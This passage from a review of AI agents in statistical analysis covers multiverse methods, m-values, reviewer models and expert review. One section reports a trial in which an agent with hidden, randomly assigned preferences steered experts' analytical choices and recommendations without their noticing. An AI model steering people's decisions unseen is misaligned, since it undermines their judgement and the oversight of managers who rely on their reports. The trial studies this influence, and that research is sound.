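Gao and Xiao repeated the whole procedure with GPT-5.6 Sol, which reached the same overall verdict as Claude on six of the ten papers. On Papers A, D and H, the two models differed in how they calculated p-values. For Paper D's first outcome, 78% of specifications were significant under Claude's method. GPT-5.6 Sol counted none as significant because it judged that the study had too few independent units for an informative p-value. For Paper H, the share of significant specifications was 0% with Claude and 38% with GPT-5.6 Sol.

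On Paper I, GPT-5.6 Sol never proposed the adjustment for different trends, and 46% of its specifications were significant, compared with 10% of Claude's. In the cases the researchers observed, leaving out an important option made the paper look more robust, so they recommend combining the lists from several models.

GPT-6 Astra then repeated only the screening for four of the papers. It accepted none of the proposed methods for calculating p-values on Papers A and D. All three models agreed on Paper B, where the level of clustering has a textbook answer. Models therefore seem fairly dependable at applying settled rules, but a statistician should choose the p-value method where experts still disagree.

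### The m-value

A multiverse analysis can also show how unusual a particular result is. Miao and colleagues measure this with the m-value, where "m" stands for multiverse. It compares a reported result with the results of many sampled analyses of the same data:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of results at or below the reported one) and (share at or above it).

Doubling the smaller share counts extreme results in both directions, as a two-sided p-value does. If 20 of 1,000 sampled analyses are at least as extreme as the reported one, with 10 in each direction, then m = 2 × 10/1,000 = 0.02. If the direction was predicted in advance, a user can skip the doubling, and 20 analyses at least as extreme in that direction would again give m = 0.02.

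An m-value shows how extreme a result is compared with those from other analyses of the same data, whereas a p-value compares it with what the same analysis would find in hypothetical new data. One human team in the immigration study reported an effect 12.2 standard errors below zero, which gives a p-value of practically zero. Its m-value was 0.03, so very few analyses of the same data gave such an extreme result.

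To estimate the m-value, Miao and colleagues had 60 agents, with personas for, against or neutral towards immigration, fit about 6,000 specifications. They kept the 4,392 that passed another model's review. The middle 95% of the estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as an average confidence interval, so the choice of analysis created more uncertainty than sampling did. Generating these analyses cost about $100, and the same set can be reused for any number of reported results on that question.

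A high m-value shows only that a result is typical. If most of the sampled analyses share a mistake, a correct result may look unusual.

### Which analyses count

The m-value depends on which analyses the agents sample and how often. In an invented example, 1% of analyses that measure immigration by the number of residents, and 10% of those that measure it by new arrivals, are at least as positive as a reported result. If agents measure residents 90% of the time,

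m = 2 × (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.10) = 0.038.

If they use each measure half the time, m is 0.11. The reported result is unusual by the 0.05 threshold in the first case but not in the second, even though the data and the result are the same in both.

No calculation can determine the right mix of measures. The mix could reflect how often experts use each measure, or give each defensible measure equal weight. Gao and Xiao count every combination once, so their percentages don't depend on the agents' habits, but the percentages would still change if they added several similar options for one choice.

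Some evidence suggests that the mix of analyses does not depend much on which company's model is used. When Miao and colleagues sampled analyses with GPT-5.4 in Codex instead of Sonnet 4.6, 93% of the human results stayed on the same side of the 0.05 threshold. But both models may leave out the same methods, since about 20% of the human specifications used a type of statistical model that the agents never produced.

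This makes it harder to use m-values as evidence of selective reporting. Among statistically significant results, 40% of the human teams' results had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents'. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting by the human teams. But a human result can also look extreme because the agents never tried the method that produced it.

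### Choices that fixed lists miss

Researchers often describe a multiverse by listing the choices in advance. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) instead built the list from the code of finished analyses. It used 204 runs from the study by Bertran and colleagues, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 analyzed the football question, and scripts from 19 human teams.

A model first splits each script into individual decisions and merges those that do the same thing. It then groups decisions as competing options if a competent analyst could not do both in one script. An analyst can adjust for a player's position and also exclude players with no skin-tone rating, so these are separate choices. Treating skin tone as a continuous scale or as two groups is one choice with two options, unless an analyst tries one as an extra check on the other.

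The 223 analyses contained 317 choices with 777 options. Only 17 of the choices both came up in at least a quarter of the analyses and clearly divided the analysts. When Bertran and colleagues sorted their agents' decisions into 21 fixed categories, 33% of 1,120 decisions fit none of them. Balaji and colleagues also compared their map with a shorter list from the same study. That list lacked 60% of the most common decision points, including several that appeared in more than half of the analyses. A fixed list can easily miss decisions such as switching off all software warnings.

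The written reports also left out many decisions. The agents' reports let readers recover about 64% of the decisions in the code, and the human teams' reports about 53%. Someone has to examine the code to make a complete list.

A longer list of choices did not explain most of the disagreement. On analyses held back from the fitting, 36 of the choices together predicted about 29% of the variation in the agents' verdicts and only 8% of the variation in their estimated odds ratios. How an agent calculated standard errors had the most influence on its verdict.

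The map depends on a model's judgement. Repeated grouping of the same input produced between about 281 and 317 choices, with rare choices causing most of the variation. When the researchers rebuilt the map from the start, all 40 choices that had appeared in more than ten analyses reappeared. The map cost $804, which is more than most users would spend on one question, but a field that often reuses the same dataset could share the cost.

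### A reviewer model

A reviewer model checks an analysis for mistakes. It can find errors of judgement that an assertion would miss, such as adjusting for whether patients confirmed their appointment when estimating the effect of reminders. It also costs little. Gao and Xiao's procedure used eight agent sessions and cost $56 for the median paper, or about $7 per session.

The main drawback is false alarms. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Chelate and Heuer, 2026) found that reviewer models almost always caught errors planted in statistical scripts, but also flagged between 17% and 50% of correct scripts. Suppose that 20 of 100 analyses contain a serious error and the reviewer finds all 20. At those rates, it will also flag between 14 and 40 of the 80 correct ones, so between 33% and 59% of its warnings will be right.

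Reviewers find fewer of the errors that occur in real research. Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026), cited in the same paper, found that the best models caught 46.7% of the discrepancies between published articles and their code. The paper also cites a study in which an AI auditor did far better with the logs and code than with the article alone. This supports giving the reviewer the whole folder, including the logs and code.

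Using several reviewers finds more errors. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) tested five models on 24 known faults in benchmark tasks that experts had revised. In one task, the answer key dropped some genes without any instruction to do so, and in another it adjusted for sex although the question had not mentioned it. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, exactly identified 13 of the 24 faults, and the five models together identified 20. But false alarms add up too. If each of five reviewers wrongly flags 17% of correct analyses, and their mistakes are independent, at least one of them will flag

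1 − 0.83⁵ ≈ 61%

of the correct analyses.

Specific instructions probably help a reviewer find errors. Gao and Xiao told their reviewer to look for options whose code did not match their label, weights that never reached the model, and dates that the program had misread. Across the ten papers, the reviewer found five errors that would have made results untrustworthy and 41 other major problems. In one case, an agent had labelled an invalid procedure as a randomisation test, and the procedure would still have produced plausible numbers. Gao and Xiao do not report how many errors the reviewer missed.

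The audit by Bertran and colleagues showed that reviewing runs one at a time also doesn't fully remove the influence of a user who asks for a particular result.

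## What expert review catches and misses

Automatic checks leave some questions that only a subject expert can settle, such as whether the clinic cares about no-shows or empty slots. The expert can address these before the analysis, during it, or after the report is finished. An expert who reviews only the finished report sees the least of what the agent did.

### Before the analysis

Experts often know things about the data that the columns don't show. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) describes a task in which agents using GLM-5.2 estimated the effect of an exposure on disease. The data included follow-up visits and medication use, which both came after the exposure. Adjusting for either could hide part of the effect, as adjusting for confirmation would in the clinic's study.

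The researchers tried two additions to the prompt. In one, they stated that the target was the total causal effect. In the other, they also explained that the visits and medication came after the exposure. They conclude that how a user frames a question may matter less when the user knows the right analysis and specifies it.

Users without statistical training may not know which facts to mention. In *When Statisticians Can Also Be AI Engineers, What Could We Build?*, Zhu (2026) argues that agents should ask for missing information that could change the analysis, such as whether patients started a drug before or after the exposure. Zhu reviewed a selection of data-analysis agents and found little documented support for such questions. Zhu offers two working designs, but it is still unclear how much the questions improve the results.

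An expert who only sets the direction will also miss many decisions. In usage data from June 2026, Anthropic found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions in Claude Code sessions but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as what code to write. This division of labour suits software better than statistics. In the eye study, for example, the choice between ">" and "≥" was an execution decision, and it removed 184 eyes from the data.

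### Reviewing the finished report

Miao and colleagues tested how much experts can tell from a report. They took 40 of the final analyses by agents with opposing beliefs, ten for each of the study's four questions and half from each side. Three reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field judged each analysis, giving 120 judgments. They received the research question, a description of the data, and a summary of the outcome, sample, covariates, model and standard errors, which is about as much as readers usually get from a published paper. They did not know that an AI had done the analyses or what it had believed.

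Most reviewers found no serious error in 31 of the 40 analyses (78%), including some from both sides of every question. Miao and colleagues conclude that the opposing findings came from sound analyses.

The reviewers' disagreement with each other weakens that conclusion. On average they passed 69% of analyses, and the agreement between pairs of reviewers was low, with an AC1 of 0.30. With chance agreement at 2 × 0.31 × 0.69 ≈ 0.43, two reviewers must have given the same verdict on about

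0.43 + 0.30 × (1 − 0.43) ≈ 60%

of analyses. Two people who each passed 69% of the analyses at random would agree on 0.69² + 0.31² ≈ 57%. The table compares the split of votes that fits the published figures with the split to expect from random voting.

| Reviewers who passed the analysis | Analyses, estimated | Analyses, if votes were random |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 14 | 13 |
| Two | 17 | 18 |
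| One | 7 | 8 |
| None | 2 | 1 |

The two columns are almost the same, so a pass from one of these reviewers reveals very little about a particular analysis. The reviewers may have had different ideas of what counts as a serious error, or the summaries may have given them too little information. They didn't have the code, so they could not have found a bad join or a misread missing-value code. The 78% is weak evidence that those 31 analyses were sound and better evidence that experts can't reliably identify bad analyses from a summary.

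### What the report leaves out

The reviewers also could not see the other 99 specifications that each agent had fitted. Suppose one agent plans a single regression, runs it and gets p = 0.03, while another runs 100 regressions and reports the same one because it gave p = 0.03. The two reports could be identical, although only the first p-value can be taken at face value.

Miao and colleagues trained a classifier on the immigration data to predict the direction of an estimate from a description of the analytic choices. Its ROC-AUC was 0.92, so the choices largely determined the direction. Someone who knew the dataset well could therefore pick a defensible analysis that would probably give the answer they wanted, without running all the alternatives. An auditor could use the same classifier to check whether a report's choices all push the estimate in the same direction.

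Human analysts also leave many decisions unreported. In *The Influence of Hidden Researcher Decisions in Applied Microeconomics*, seven researchers independently replicated each of two published results. No two researchers reported the same sample size, and many of the decisions behind those differences would probably not have appeared in a published paper. The standard deviation of their estimates was three to four times the typical standard error.

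When an agent did the analysis, a reviewer can at least ask for the log. Claude Code, for example, saves a log of each session on the user's computer, including abandoned work. The log would include the 100 regressions, but not an earlier session that the user had deleted.

### Working alongside the agent

An expert who works with the agent throughout can see the code and the intermediate results. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) describes 20 professionals who thought aloud while using an agent on a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more work to the agent completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Those with more expertise tended to split the task into parts and check the agent's output, but completed less of the test.

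That study concerned mistakes. Experts seem much less inclined to resist an agent's preference when it is defensible. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports an October 2026 trial by Anthropic and its fellows programme in which 50 causal inference practitioners worked with Claude Code. Their task was to estimate how much an advisory service helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, and then recommend whether to expand or end the service.

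Participants faced four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. One was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or relative to operating costs, and another was whether to compare farms at one level of productivity with similar farms or to use difference-in-differences (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). Without the participants' knowledge, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each decision. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) adds that the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Its hidden instructions told it to argue honestly and to change its mind if the data clearly favoured the other option.

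Participants chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with an expected 50% if the agent had no influence. The agent's support for an option raised the chance that a participant would choose it from about 14% to 86%.

Some of these people may have gone along with the agent because they had no preference. But the agent also swayed people who had already taken a side, who were 53 points more likely to switch when it was assigned to the other side.

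Small technical choices of this kind can decide the recommendation. Suppose the service raises yields per hectare by 6% and operating costs per hectare by 4%. Yield relative to costs then rises by 1.06/1.04 − 1 ≈ 1.9%. If the cooperative wants a gain of at least 3%, it would expand the service based on yield per hectare but end it based on yield relative to costs. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations from the agent's assigned preferences on the analytical decisions alone, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

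The agent also had an assigned preference about the recommendation, but its effect was smaller and less certain, at 17 points (p = 0.069). The agent may therefore have influenced the outcome mostly through the method, where a manager reading the recommendation would be least likely to look for that influence.

The participants' own accounts gave little sign of this. They mostly remembered their choices correctly, and over half felt that the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Organisations should not rely on analysts' own reports of how much the AI influenced them.

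Both options were defensible every time, so following the agent was not an error. The trial therefore measures deference and can't show how often the same people would have accepted a wrong analysis. Participants may also have deferred more readily about a fictional cooperative than they would about their own research. The researchers registered their analysis plan after 17 people had started, but the 72-point effect is too large for that to matter much.

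The agent may still have made the analyses better overall. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, reports that 55% of analyses had serious flaws without AI and 6% with it. It does not identify who did the analyses without AI, so the comparison may be unfair. If the figures are roughly right, most teams would do better to keep the agent and change how they use it. According to the same report, the researchers suggest that agents present the best case for both options or ask for the user's view first. An expert can get much of the same benefit by writing down the outcome, sample and method before opening the agent. A second expert who has not read the agent's arguments could check the work more independently than the one who used the agent.

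### Human, assisted and AI-led teams

The Institute for Replication, which checks published social science, ran the main trial of whether AI helps people find errors. It first released the results in 2025, and the final version is *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026). The institute randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams at seven events in 2024. Each team had seven hours to rerun a published paper's code, look for errors in the code and data, and propose two further tests of the result.

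Human-only teams could not use AI. AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT, then based on GPT-4 or GPT-4o, as much as they liked. AI-led teams were supposed to pass everything through ChatGPT without reading the article, code or data themselves.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the selected results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average minutes to reproduce them | 82 | 93 | 180 |
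| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good further tests | 88% | 86% | 63% |

AI assistance made little difference to most of the trial's results, but the assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors as the human-only teams. A major error is one that could affect the paper's claims, such as a mistake in the outcome variable. The trial offers no clear evidence that the assisted teams found fewer because they read the code less carefully. Among these teams, those that used ChatGPT less found fewer errors than those that used it more, although the differences were not statistically significant.

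Every group missed most of the errors that the organisers already knew were in the papers, which is more worrying for anyone who relies on expert review. On average, the teams missed 85% of them. The published differences between the groups imply that human-only teams missed roughly 78%, AI-assisted teams 82% and AI-led teams 93%. The teams missed this many even though they had the code, which the reviewers in the study by Miao and colleagues did not.

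A paid reviewer with more time would probably do better. The teams had one day to search for errors and do two other tasks. Some participants were master's students, and all participants became co-authors of the paper however well they did. The events also used only 12 papers, which the organisers did not choose at random.

### What has changed since 2024

Agents have become far better at getting code to run. In 2024, ChatGPT could run Python itself but not Stata or R, which the papers used. On SocSci-Repro-Bench, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 reproduced 78% of papers without human help, about twice the rate of the AI-led teams, although the papers and scoring were different.

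AI agents can now rebuild some analyses that used to take people days. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) compared an AI system with a human team that spent about 45 hours replicating a 1996 paper with code they wrote themselves. The human team was slightly more accurate on some of the demographic variables. The AI system came closer on the paper's central finding, on a table where it used the full sample, and on the figure. The 1996 paper left some choices open, such as how to build a scale of racist attitudes, and the human team warned that this creates a temptation to try definitions until the numbers match.

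An agent's failure to replicate a result is not good evidence that the result is wrong. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes an agent, Faraday, that failed to replicate several papers whose results its developers trust. The developers advise people to keep practising replication themselves and to inspect what such agents produce.

The economist Serafin Grundl compared newer agents with human economists on the same causal questions. According to the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026), the median estimates were similar, but the humans' estimates included more extreme values. AI reviewers ranked Codex with GPT-5.4 first and the human researchers last, whichever model did the reviewing. AI reviewers may rate work that resembles their own more highly, so human experts would be more convincing judges.

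None of these studies repeats the 2024 trial's search for errors, which is the part that matters most here. Reproduction rates are a poor substitute, because a script with the wrong filter will reproduce its own wrong result. A new trial with current agents could easily find that AI-assisted teams now do better than human-only ones, since reviewer models catch some coding errors that people overlook.

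### Whether to read all the code

Reading all the code is worthwhile because many errors are visible only there. An expert who read only the write-up would not have noticed the eye study's extra covariate or its missing patients.

The main argument against expert review is its cost. Brodeur and colleagues cite an average of about $365 to reproduce one economics paper, and about $750 per article for the American Economic Association's data checks. An agent run cost Miao and colleagues $1.68, so checking an analysis can cost hundreds of times as much as producing it. The $365 and $750 figures cover checks on whether the published code and data give the published results. A line-by-line search for mistakes would probably cost more.

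A rough calculation shows when the expense is worthwhile. Suppose that one analysis in five contains a serious error and that a reviewer finds 22% of them, the rate implied for the human-only teams. Finding one error then takes

1 / (0.20 × 0.22) ≈ 23 reviews,

which cost about $8,300 at $365 each. That is too much for a weekly sales chart, but it is cheap for a drug trial or a policy that affects thousands of people. A more skilled reviewer would bring the cost per error down. So would sending the reviewer only the analyses that automatic checks or repeated runs have flagged, as long as those checks are better than chance at picking out the bad ones.

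For most work between those extremes, the most efficient review is probably to read only the code that determines the answer. This is usually the code that filters and joins the data, handles missing values, defines the outcome, and specifies the model and its standard errors. In the eye study, reading just the filter and the model formula would have exposed both errors. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists in 2026, adds that someone who delegates an analysis should know which files the agent opened and whether the results can be reproduced.

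Medicines regulators also tie the amount of checking to the stakes. In draft guidance from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration asks companies to assess the risk of each AI model they use to produce evidence about a drug. The risk depends on how much the decision relies on the model's output and how serious a wrong decision would be. An agent that produced the main result of a trial would rank high on both counts.

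In its September 2024 reflection paper, the European Medicines Agency treats AI that analyses trial data as part of the statistical analysis. For late-stage trials, it expects the statistical analysis plan to describe the data preparation and fix the models in advance. An agent that makes new choices on each run would have difficulty meeting that standard. A company could instead have the agent write the script, have a statistician review it line by line, and lock it before anyone knows which patients received the drug.

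The American Statistical Association's 2022 ethical guidelines make statisticians responsible for their own work. The guidelines predate analysis agents, so they do not specify how much of an agent's code a statistician has to read before signing off on the result.
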